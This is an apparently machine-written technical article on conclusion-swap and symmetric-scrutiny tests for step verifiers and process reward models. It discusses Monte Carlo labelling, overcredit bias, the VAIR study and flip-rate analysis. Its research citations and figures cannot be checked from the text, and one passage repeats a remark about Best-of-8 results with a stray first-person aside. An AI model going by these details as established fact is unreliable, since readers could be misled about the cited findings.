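# Conclusion-swap and symmetric-scrutiny tests for step verifiers

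## What a step verifier scores and how the conclusion can enter

A step verifier is a model that scores the individual steps of a written argument. Developers use step verifiers to choose among a language model's solutions, to steer a model as it writes, and to supply rewards during training. In all of these uses, a step's score should depend on whether the step follows from what came before it, but it may also depend on the argument's conclusion. A verifier may pass a bad step because the answer is right, or fault a good one because the answer is wrong or unwelcome. Conclusion-swap tests look for this dependence by changing the conclusion while holding the quality of the argument fixed. Symmetric-scrutiny tests compare how closely a verifier checks arguments for opposite conclusions.

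### Validity and truth

A reasoning trace is a written argument split into numbered steps, running from a question or a set of premises to a conclusion. Here is one for the question "Write 16/64 in lowest terms":

1. Both numbers contain the digit 6.
2. Cancelling the 6 from top and bottom leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is invalid, because the same move would turn 16/62, which equals 8/31, into 1/2. Step 3 does follow from step 2.

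Step 3 is inferentially valid, but step 2 is not. A step is valid if it follows from the premises and the earlier steps, whether or not it is true. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) likewise defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a sequence of steps and outputs "yes" if the last step is a valid inference from the rest, assuming the rest is correct.

Other work includes truth in the definition of a correct step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow, and they treat everything after the first error as spoiled. This matters for any test that changes the conclusion, because under such a definition a verifier correctly marks down the last step when someone puts a false answer there.

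Answers and reasoning can go right or wrong separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | Divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | Cancel the 6s to get 1/4 |
| Wrong answer | The worksheet misprints the fraction as 16/46; dividing by 2 gives 8/23, and the answer key has 1/4 | Subtract 12 from top and bottom to get 4/52, which is 1/13 |

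The bottom-left case needs a false premise or a bad answer key, because valid steps from true premises can only reach true conclusions. So a wrong answer to a well-posed problem does prove that there is an error somewhere, though not where. (Bad keys are not rare. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, cites a figure of about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, that wrong reference answers affect.)

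A right answer proves much less about the steps than a wrong one does, and traces that reach a right answer through flawed steps cause most of the trouble. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such traces by hand. Some contain a slip that cannot affect the answer, such as computing x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Some apply an operation without checking its preconditions. Some use an unsound method that happens to give the right number, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others contain what the paper calls miracle steps, where the correct expression appears after confused working, with no derivation.

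Errors in reasoning are not equally serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning, and found only two in which the argument for the answer failed. In both, the model reached the answer by luck. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to check what kind of flaw a test uses before reading much into a verifier's failure to flag it.

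### Process reward models and generative verifiers

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that its developers have trained to give each step a numerical score. Alibaba's Qwen team describes a typical construction: Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took a language model tuned for mathematics, replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a number, and trained that number at the last token of each step. The score of step t is then

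r_t = f(question, steps 1 to t)

Nothing after step t appears in the formula. The architecture enforces this, since each position in such a model can draw only on the text up to that position. If a trace of T steps states its answer only in the last step, changing that answer cannot change any score before r_T. The conclusion can still influence earlier scores, because many traces announce the answer early ("we will show that x = 5"), and a model that is good at mathematics may have some idea of the answer from the question alone.

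A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes how the model first writes a critique and then scores the step based on it. In *GenPRM* (2025), the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes" after its reasoning, and one version also writes and runs code to check the step.

Generative verifiers often get the whole solution at once. The one in *ScalePRM* (2025) takes a question and a full solution, writes a rationale and a verdict for each step, and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution. The formula above doesn't describe such a verifier, because the solution's last line is already in its input when it starts evaluating step 1.

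### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.9 on a step could mean that the step is very probably correct, or that a trace that has got this far will very probably end in the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that people call both kinds of model PRMs. In reinforcement learning, the second quantity is called a value function.

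The second meaning comes from Monte Carlo labelling, which developers use because paying people to mark every step is expensive, while checking a final answer against a key costs almost nothing. To label step t, a developer has a model (the completer) continue the trace from step t N times and counts the continuations, K, that reach the correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual rules for turning K into a label. The soft label is K/N, and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

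With N = 8 on the digit-cancelling trace, all eight continuations after step 2 will probably succeed, because all that remains is to write down 1/4. The invalid step would then get a perfect label under either rule.

Harder problems produce errors in both directions. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so difficult that the completer succeeds from there only one time in ten. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and the hard rule then labels the valid step as incorrect. Now suppose another step is invalid, but the completer still reaches the right answer one time in five. At least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, so the hard rule usually labels this step as correct. The invalid step's soft label is, on average, twice that of the valid one.

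Some of this is sampling noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects to training a model on K/N as if it were the true probability, because repeating the procedure could easily give a different count. It proposes treating the label as K successes in N trials. But more sampling cannot fix the underlying mismatch. With 64 continuations instead of eight, the hard rule would almost always label the invalid step in the example as correct.

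The two meanings are completely distinct at the last step. Once the trace contains its answer, nothing is left to continue, so the "chance of reaching the right answer" is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A PRM that has learned the second meaning perfectly should therefore change r_T when someone swaps the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from three sources to measure how the choice of labels affects a verifier, and tested each PRM on two tasks. In Best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if that solution's answer is right. In ProcessBench, it has to find the first erroneous step in a trace or report that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed traces and its accuracy on clean traces.

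| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tasks, as one would expect if Monte Carlo labels teach a model to predict answers. But I would put little weight on the Best-of-8 column.

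The Best-of-8 column deserves little weight, though. Its scores span only one percentage point, and a majority vote among the eight solutions, with no verifier, scored 66.2%. The ProcessBench gap is stronger evidence, especially between the first two rows, which use the same questions and solutions and differ only in their labels.

To fix this, the team kept a training example only when the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model's labels put the error in the same place. This filter removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels alone.

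Among later papers, *SCAN* (2025) agrees that a PRM with Monte Carlo labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer, and tries to clean up the labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) still trains directly on soft Monte Carlo estimates, for about 200,000 traces. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adopts the second meaning and trains a model to predict the final reward at every token, while stating that this prediction is not the "intrinsic" quality of the text so far. Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor answer keys, and train a PRM on the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Readers therefore need to check a PRM's training data to know which of the two quantities its score represents.

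### Four routes from the conclusion to the score

The first way the conclusion can enter a verifier's scores is through its training labels, and Monte Carlo labelling is the clearest example. Generative verifiers can also come to depend on the conclusion through their training data. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares two ways of selecting the examples of written checking used to train ThinkPRM. One filter kept an example if its verdicts on the steps matched the step labels. The other checked only whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The second filter kept almost twice as many examples (128,000 against 65,000), but the verifier trained on them was substantially worse.

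Jia and colleagues ran into an extreme version. They wanted to train a PRM from final answers alone, on the principle that a trace is wrong if any step in it is wrong, and at first they took the highest error probability among the steps as the prediction for the whole trace. The model soon gave meaningful scores only at the final step and a trivial value everywhere else. It had turned into an outcome reward model, the kind that judges only the answer. (They fixed this with a softer weighting that gives every step some share of the training signal.)

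The conclusion can also enter through the text that the verifier reads. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a verifier that receives the problem and the earlier, current and later steps, with an instruction to judge the current step strictly by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Whether a model obeys this instruction has to be tested. There is still a decent reason to include the later steps, because models often make a slip and correct it further down, and a verifier that stops at the slip will fault a sound solution. The prompt in *OPV* (2025) allows for such corrections. It also mentions reference answers as guides and has the verifier accept a whole solution if the final conclusion is correct and at least one of its approaches is sound, which makes the conclusion part of the marking scheme. A reference answer also doesn't help with the traces that most need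 checking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that the error in its 24 cases was invisible from the final answer, so supplying the answer did not help a monitor find it.

The conclusion can also enter by a third route, in which a verifier with no answer key solves the problem itself. One prompt in *Variation in Verification* (2025) requires the model to solve the question before giving its verdict on someone else's solution. This is sensible for judging answers, but a model judging steps may take the shortcut of comparing answers and reading the steps leniently if they match. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) treats this shortcut as a confound and controls for it with a dataset of solutions that have valid answers but invalid steps. This route is the hardest to block, because hiding the stated answer doesn't stop the verifier from working it out.

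The fourth way the conclusion can enter is through the rule that combines the step scores into one score for the trace. The usual rules take the product, the minimum or the last score. Zhang and colleagues found that in Best-of-8, the last score worked best for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs with human or judge labels. This fits what the two kinds of score mean. Monte Carlo scores estimate the chance of eventual success at each step. These chances are not independent, so multiplying them makes no sense. The last score already reflects the whole trace and is also close to a verdict on the answer.

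Taking the product or minimum of the step scores does not necessarily keep the answer from affecting the total. For four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so in those solutions the answer line affected the total most.

Some systems write the dependence into the rule on purpose. PRISM, an inference system from 2026 whose name stands for "PRM-guided Refinement, Iteration, and Selection Mechanisms", improves a pool of candidate solutions over several rounds. Its verifier is a prompted language model that marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and then marks the final answer separately. The system computes the share of good steps, with a neutral step counting half, and converts it into a trace score:

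- 0.5 + 0.5 × share, if the verifier judges the answer right
- 0.3 × share, if it judges the answer wrong
- 0.6 × share, if it cannot tell

A ten-step trace in which every step earns +1 scores only 0.3 if the verifier judges the answer wrong. A trace with four good steps and six bad ones scores 0.7 if the verifier judges the answer right, and even one with no good steps would then score 0.5. The verifier has no answer key here, so it judges the answer by its own view of the problem, and the third route therefore contributes to the fourth.

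This design is reasonable for a system meant to produce right answers. But it means that a conclusion-swap test on PRISM's trace scores would show a large effect even if the verifier had marked every step impartially. A test of the verifier itself has to use the step marks before the rule combines them.

### Overcredit bias

A verifier that passes a flawed step in a trace with a right answer may pass flawed steps whatever the answer is. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use the term "overcredit bias" for the tendency to give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. They trace it partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full traces are, because one incorrect step makes the whole trace incorrect while the correct steps before it keep their positive labels. A model trained on each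 step separately gets mostly positive labels, so it tends to score steps as correct.

Step verifiers can lean heavily toward accepting steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that a 7B PRM from the Qwen team accepted 95.4% of correct steps and rejected only 30.7% of incorrect ones, while ThinkPRM accepted 83.3% of correct steps and rejected 50.9% of incorrect ones. They describe the pattern as consistent across existing models, but GenPRM showed the opposite pattern in the same comparison, accepting 52.3% of correct steps and rejecting 73.9% of incorrect ones.

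They also prove that when a verifier picks from a large number of samples, wrongly rejecting good samples only slows the process, while wrongly passing bad ones limits the chance of picking a good one. If a share p of the samples is good and the verifier wrongly passes a share α of the bad ones, that chance cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)α), however many samples there are. With p and α both at one half, the limit is two thirds.

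Their remedy is a training recipe also called PRISM ("Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling"), unrelated to the inference system above. It trains a PRM on pairs of steps with the same preceding text, teaching it to score the correct step above the incorrect one. Some of the incorrect steps are later steps from the same trace, moved to an earlier point where nothing yet supports them. A true final answer that appears too early thus counts as a bad step, which is close to training against miracle steps. On PRMBench, another benchmark for step errors, the recipe cut the rate of wrongly accepted steps from 69.3% to 47.1%.

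Overcredit bias changes how one should read a well-known result from Zhang and colleagues. On ProcessBench traces with a right answer and a flawed step, they found that every public PRM they tested, except their own new ones, located the error in fewer than half of the cases on average. They read this as tolerance for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Their tables also allow a comparison with all flawed traces, whatever the answer. On the very hard problems in the Omni-MATH portion, the PRM trained on human labels located 28.2% of the errors in right-answer traces and 29.8% of the errors overall. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a public PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, located 14.7% and 14.2%. This is not a clean test, because the overall figures include the right-answer traces and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, both PRMs missed most errors in both groups, and there is no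 sign on these problems that the right answer made the errors harder to find.

### Three senses of "favoured"

The conclusion a verifier favours may be known to be correct, believable, or preferred. It is known to be correct when the verifier has the answer key or has solved the problem reliably. It is believable when it fits what the model has learned about the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) covers the resulting confusion of plausibility with validity, a counterpart of belief bias in people. A conclusion is preferred when the model tends to endorse it on a question with no settled answer, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

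A conclusion can be correct without being believable. In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors, switching doors wins two times in three, but many people who have seen the proof still find this unbelievable. Correctness, belief and preference can also affect a verifier's scores in different ways. Monte Carlo labels need an answer key, so they can only make the scores depend on whether the conclusion is correct, whereas a belief or a preference can enter through the text the verifier reads and its own assessment of the question.

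They also differ in how much evidence they provide of an error in the steps. A wrong answer to a well-posed mathematical problem guarantees that the steps contain an error. An implausible conclusion is a reason to suspect an error, which may be in the premises or the reasoning. The fact that a conclusion is unwelcome is not evidence of an error.

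## Changing only the stated answer

The simplest conclusion-swap test is the answer-only swap. A tester has the verifier judge a trace, replaces only the final answer, and has the verifier judge the trace again. If the verifier gives repeatable results, any change in its scores comes from the new answer.

Whether a changed verdict is a sign of bias depends on the trace. Suppose someone reduces 16/64 by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16, and ends with "The answer is 1/4". If a tester changes that line to "The answer is 1/5", it no longer follows from the division. The verifier should then reject the trace, so a changed verdict is not a sign of bias in this case.

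The trace that cancels the 6s is a better test item. It is flawed whether it ends in 1/4 or 1/5, so a verifier that changes its verdict on the whole trace must be wrong once. The flip rate (the share of items on which the verdict changes when the conclusion changes) is therefore easiest to interpret on traces that were already invalid before the change.

Even in these items, swapping the answer adds a second error to the trace, because the cancelling step still leaves 1/4 and a final answer of 1/5 contradicts it. A verifier that missed the bad cancellation can now reject the trace because of this contradiction.

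The swap can also run from a wrong answer to the right one. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) overwrote the final answers of incorrect solutions with the correct ones to make deliberately poor training data for a verifier. A tester can easily make flawed traces with right answers this way. Such traces also occur without editing. In the same paper, 59% of a model's solutions had the right answer, and GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those.

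### What the swap can move in a PRM

A left-to-right PRM scores each step from the question and the text so far, so swapping the answer in the last of T steps leaves r_1 to r_(T−1) unchanged (the prefix argument). In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) express this as a zero gradient of each step's score with respect to any later step. If an earlier score changes by more than a rounding error, either the edit touched an earlier step or the verifier doesn't read strictly from left to right.

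Only the last score and the combined score can change. The table below covers the three usual combining rules and the average of the step scores, which *VersaPRM* (2025) also considers. In the table, the swap changes the last score from a to b, and m, P and S are the minimum, product and sum of the earlier scores. The example column uses a three-step trace with earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.8, where the last score falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

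| Combining rule | Before the swap | After the swap | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last score | a | b | 0.90 → 0.10 |
| Minimum | min(m, a) | min(m, b) | 0.80 → 0.10 |
| Product | P × a | P × b | 0.65 → 0.07 |
| Average | (S + a)/T | (S + b)/T | 0.87 → 0.60 |

Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so if only the last score changes, it can change by up to 1, but the average over T steps can change by at most 1/T, or 0.1 in a ten-step trace.

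The minimum needs more care because developers often pair it with a cut-off, such as accepting a trace only if every step scores at least 0.5. If the PRM scores an earlier step below 0.5, the trace fails whatever its answer is. Changing the answer can therefore flip the verdict only if the PRM passed every earlier step, including the flawed one, and the flip then comes entirely from the last step. In the cancelling trace, marking down "The answer is 1/5" is correct, since the step before it gives 1/4.

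A left-to-right PRM scores earlier steps without seeing the final answer, so this test cannot show that the answer softened the score of an earlier flawed step. It does measure how much the combined score depends on the answer line, which could be a lot for the four public PRMs that gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. To test whether an answer can affect the scores of the working, the tester has to state it early, for example by opening the trace with "We will show that the answer is 1/4", and make the swap there as well. The swap can then affect every score after that statement.

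The limit does not apply to BiPRM, a PRM by Zhang, Gao and colleagues that reads the trace both forwards and in reverse and scores each step with a weighted mix of the two readings. The answer comes first in the reversed reading, so changing it can change the score of every step. Reading in reverse is reasonable because an early step, such as the hypothesis in a proof by induction, can be hard to judge without the steps that use it. With one small base model, adding the reversed reading raised the average F1 on ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating first errors, from 24.6 to 30.2. The gain could come from checking how the steps fit together, or from using the answer as a hint. Changing only the answer and comparing BiPRM's scores on the earlier steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

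Generative verifiers that receive the whole solution at once aren't subject to the limit either.

### The VAIR study

Mingzhong Sun and colleagues tested verifiers of this kind in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Their dataset, VAIR (for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), contains 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems. The team started from sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws while keeping the answer:

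- Missing premises (258 items): they removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a number that nobody supplied.
- Shuffled reasoning (259 items): they put the steps in random order.
- Missing reasoning (228 items): they deleted an essential step.
- Circular reasoning (256 items): they had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, write a solution that asserts the answer in pompous language without deriving it.

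The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Some came through ProcessBench, whose solutions are recent enough that several of the tested models are unlikely to have memorised them.

There were two control sets of 861 solutions each. One paired sound reasoning with right answers, and the other contained flawed solutions with wrong answers, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote. The team also had the models solve the original problems.

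Nine large reasoning models, language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The team counted a grade as correct if a sound solution received 3 or a flawed one received less than 3. In a smaller version of the experiment, 195 people recruited online each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Nine models, accuracy (%) | People, accuracy (%) |
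| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving the problem | 94.7 or more | 80.8 |
| Grading sound reasoning, right answer | 90.5 to 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Grading flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 97.4 to 99.9 | 80.3 |
| Grading flawed reasoning, valid answer (VAIR) | 25.2 to 83.4 | 74.5 |

OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on VAIR. Newer models did much better, with GPT-5 at 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.4%. However, all nine models did worse on VAIR than on either control set.

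People beat most of the models on VAIR, but they graded only GSM8K problems, while the models' scores also cover MATH problems, which the models graded less accurately. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, while every model rejected less than 10%. Some of people's success with flawed solutions may therefore come from a greater readiness to reject any solution.

### Whether the answer explains the gap

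Models caught nearly all the flawed solutions with wrong answers and missed many of those with valid ones. The answer may not be the only cause, because the two sets also have different flaws. One sound solution has 18,000 − 3,000 = 15,000, where Gemini's flawed version has 12,000. A grader can catch that arithmetic mistake without looking at the final answer. Deleting or reordering steps, by contrast, can leave a solution in which every line is true.

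Sun and colleagues did test whether models might recognise Gemini's style and associate it with bad reasoning. They generated 240 more wrong-answer solutions that imitated the originals in tone, notation and layout. Five models still caught between 88.75% and 99.58% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, down from 97.4% on the first set, so style may have helped it a little there. The imitations still contained Gemini's own errors, so this control does not remove the difference in flaws.

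The VAIR flaws also vary in how clearly they make a step invalid. In one missing-reasoning item, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that he rode 25 miles between the stops, but omits the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. The conclusion follows from the question and the earlier steps, so the step is valid by the definition of inferential validity, despite the missing working. DeepSeek R1 gave this solution full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally". People were close to chance on missing-reasoning items too.

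Shuffled solutions are a similar case. GPT-5.4 called one solution's scrambled order "not ideal" and gave it a 3. The grading instructions include an example of scrambled steps and assign it a 1, so the model did not follow its instructions. It may not treat the order of true statements as a serious fault, in which case the answer had little to do with the grade. Circular solutions are much more clearly invalid, and the models caught most of them.

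Effort doesn't explain the failures in any simple way. People spent significantly less time grading a solution than solving a problem, but the models produced significantly more tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems. Token counts don't show whether a model spent that effort on the student's steps or on solving the problem again, so the team looked at what the models wrote.

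### Reading the models' written checking

The team had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify each grader's written reasoning, or a summary of it where the developer hides the full text. It labelled whether the grader solved the problem itself or traced the student's steps, and whether the grader missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or penalised it. On VAIR solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves, found that their answer matched the student's, and then missed or excused the flaw. Excuses largely disappeared when the student's answer was wrong.

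This is suggestive, but the labels are rough. Haiku's workflow labels matched the team's on 73% of the 100 examples that the team also labelled by hand, and about 51% would match by chance given how often each side used each label. The instructions to Haiku also define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so the definition includes the failure it is supposed to help explain.

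Not all the invented justifications are absurd. One circular solution concerns a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. It attributes the answer, 20 trucks, to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also says that 20 is the only number that adds up to 60 with its double. GPT-6 Astra credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave full marks. The study counts this as an invented justification because the student never wrote the equation, but the student did state the same condition in words.

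### Looking inside the models

Sun and colleagues then examined four models with public weights: GPT-oss-20B from OpenAI and three sizes of Qwen3 from Alibaba. They gave these models a shorter prompt, with instructions to answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and to reject gaps and invalid steps even if the final answer is right.

The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations, on sound solutions the model had accepted and flawed ones it had rejected. The best probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate on new examples of the same two kinds, but worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. The team also applied probes at ten points during the model's written checking. For the flawed solutions it accepted, the estimated probability that the solution was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

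The team takes this as evidence that a valid answer overrides the model's internal sense of the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, since the verdict matched the solution's true status in every training example. Such a probe would also fail on solutions the model wrongly accepted, and its output would rise as the model neared its verdict.

The results differ by type of flaw. For this breakdown, the team also trained the probe on the solutions that fooled the model. When the reasoning was shuffled, GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the flawed solutions, but the probe identified 84.0% of them. If both figures cover the same items, the probe must have been right about roughly four in five of the shuffled solutions that fooled the model. So the model had the information, but it didn't determine the verdict. Missing premises showed almost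 no such gap (68.2% for the model, 66.4% for the probe), which suggests that the model didn't detect the invented facts at all. Neither result shows what the final answer contributed, so the team had to change the answer to find out.

### The flip rates

Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions with whole-number answers that a model had marked correct, and added 1 to each answer. In the simplest test, they edited the text and had the model grade it again, which is an answer-only swap. They also used causal patching, in which they ran the model on the edited text, saved its activations at the answer, and inserted them while the model processed the original text. They patched every layer at once, and then only the layer where the probe worked best.

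| Model | Edited text, flip rate (%) | Patch at all layers (%) | Patch at one layer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 | 44.1 |

Editing the answer flipped at least half of the verdicts in every model. Patching all layers gave similar results, which is unsurprising because it does nearly the same thing as editing the text. The single-layer patch is more informative about the mechanism because it shows that activations in one layer account for a good part of the effect.

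These rates don't rank the models by how much they depend on the answer, because each rate covers only the flawed solutions that the model had passed. Weighted by the number of items, the detection rates for the four flaws imply that Qwen3-235B passed about 34% of the flawed solutions, GPT-oss-20B about 43% and Qwen3-4B about 54%. If the whole-number items are typical, the swap would flip about 30%, 30% and 27% of *all* the flawed solutions, respectively, a much narrower range than 50.5% to 87.3%.

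The choice of items also means that verdicts can only flip one way, from "Correct" to "Incorrect". Some verdicts might flip after any small edit to the text, so a good control would be to rewrite the answer without changing its value, for example by replacing 9 with 9.0, and subtract the resulting flip rate.

### What a flipped verdict can establish

A flip shows that the verdict depended on the answer. The prompt told the model not to pass flawed reasoning just because the answer was right, but in these cases the model passed it when the answer was right and rejected it when the answer was wrong. This should worry anyone who uses such verdicts to certify reasoning.

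After the swap, a model may reject the solution because of the new answer and still miss the original flaw. The verdict covers the whole solution, and a solution with a wrong answer is incorrect in the ordinary sense. The longer rubric for the nine frontier models also requires accurate answers to every part of the question for full marks.

In one of the study's examples, a student "simplifies" an algebraic expression by appealing to an invented "Axiom of Distributional Necessity", and GPT-oss-20B passes the solution. After the team alters the answer, the model rejects the solution because the leading coefficient is 22 instead of 21. Its quoted reasons don't mention the axiom. The study labels this a strict rejection, the category for graders that spot and penalise the flaw, so the rise in strict rejections after answers are altered doesn't show how often models found the original flaw.

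A little algebra makes the ambiguity precise. Consider the flawed solutions that a verifier passed when the answer was right. After the swap, let e be the chance that it notices the altered answer, and d the chance that it now finds the original flaw. If the two are independent, the flip rate is

F = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − d)

For Qwen3-235B, the flip rate F is 0.873, which is consistent with different values of d. If the model detects 87.3% of altered answers, d is zero, meaning the right answer masked none of the flaws and the model can't detect them. If it detects only half of the altered answers, d must be about 0.75, meaning the right answer masked most of the flaws.

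Making the same swap on sound solutions gives an estimate of e. The altered answer is the only error in these solutions, so e is roughly the rate at which the verifier rejects them, after allowing for sound solutions it rejects even without the swap. A flip rate on flawed traces well above e would be evidence that changing the answer exposes flaws.

Sun and colleagues also compared flip rates across the four flaws. The rates ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, with no statistically significant differences, and they concluded that a valid answer is necessary for the failures whatever the flaw. But some groups were so small that the test could easily have failed to detect a real difference. GPT-oss-20B, for example, missed only about 6% of circular solutions, or around 16 items. One would also expect roughly equal rates if the models were mostly detecting the altered answer, since adding 1 to the answer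 is the same kind of error in every group.

The same ambiguity affects a related experiment that did not swap answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write answers with deliberately bad rationales and then judge their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' judgements matched their instructions at 0.79 when the answer was meant to be wrong and at 0.58 when it was meant to be right. This difference is consistent with the idea that a right answer makes bad reasoning harder to detect. But the rationales differed between the two conditions, and a wrong answer gives the judge an extra error to notice. The models may also have failed to write bad rationales for right answers.

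### PRMs on the VAIR solutions

Sun and colleagues also ran three PRMs on their data, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four models' accuracy ranged from 41.6% to 67.8% on VAIR, compared with 69.5% to 93.8% on flawed solutions with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a left-to-right PRM, did best on VAIR. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with missing reasoning. Sun and colleagues say these failures closely mirror the answer bias of the reasoning models.

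For left-to-right PRMs, the prefix argument counts against that description. The team used the minimum rule with a cut-off of 0.5 and tracked the lowest score so far as each solution progressed. On wrong-answer solutions, its average fell below 0.5 before the halfway point, so a final answer in the last line cannot have caused the drop. The PRM was reacting to errors in the working, which were of a different kind from those in VAIR.

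Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results for the same PRM also give little sign of a large answer effect, though the comparison is rough because the groups overlap. On MATH, the PRM located 68.1% of the errors in right-answer traces and 68.0% of the errors in all flawed traces. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the figures were 56.0% and 55.2%. On OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, it did worse on right-answer traces, locating 48.4% of the errors compared with 55.7% in all flawed traces.

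General leniency explains much of the result without reference to answers. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of different reasoning patterns, found that this PRM correctly classified 90.8% of correct steps but only 42.9% of erroneous ones. Skywork-PRM-7B, another public PRM, had the opposite problem, correctly classifying 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of erroneous ones. The overcredit bias that Agrawal and colleagues describe favours fluent, locally plausible steps, and a solution with a deleted or misplaced step still consists of such steps.

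Sun and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a PRM may give too little weight to earlier context when it scores a step. They also suggest that Monte Carlo labels pass on an answer bias. That is possible, though the Qwen team's filtering should have removed at least some of the bad labels.

### Recording the swap step by step

To find out whether the answer protects a flaw, a tester has to record the verifier's mark on the flawed step itself, before and after the swap. In the cancelling trace, that is step 2. Step 3 states the answer, and its mark ought to fall when 1/4 becomes 1/5. The possible results for step 2, going from the right answer to the wrong one, are:

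| Mark on step 2 with 1/4 | Mark on step 2 with 1/5 | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid | Invalid | The verifier finds the flaw whatever the answer is |
| Valid | Valid | The verifier misses the flaw whatever the answer is |
| Valid | Invalid | The right answer may have protected the flaw |
| Invalid | Valid | Noise, or an effect in the unexpected direction |

A verifier in the second row can still flip its verdict on the whole trace, because it can mark step 3 as wrong. A flip rate based on whole solutions would count that as dependence on the answer, even though the step marks show that the answer didn't affect how the verifier treated the flaw. Random variation puts some items in both of the last two rows, so the results are evidence of protection only if the third row has more items than the fourth.

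The verifier should also give a reason for each mark. After the swap, it might mark step 2 wrong because "this should give 1/5". That reason is worked backwards from the altered answer and misses the actual flaw, which is that cancelling digits is invalid. The tester needs to check that the reason identifies the flaw that was there before the swap.

This puts more demands on the test items, because the flaw needs a definite location and the answer line should come after it. Many VAIR items don't qualify. Shuffling spreads the fault over several steps, and deleting a step leaves nothing to mark except the step after the gap, which may be valid. A circular solution often states its answer throughout, so changing only the last line leaves the original answer in the earlier steps. Local errors such as a bad cancellation, a misapplied theorem or an unchecked division by zero are much easier to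 score, as long as the answer still comes out right.

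## Building matched traces for opposite conclusions

Changing only the final answer works when the rest of the trace could lead to either answer, but few traces are like that. An argument that a policy reduces unemployment will usually mention falling unemployment early on, so the opposite conclusion would contradict the earlier steps.

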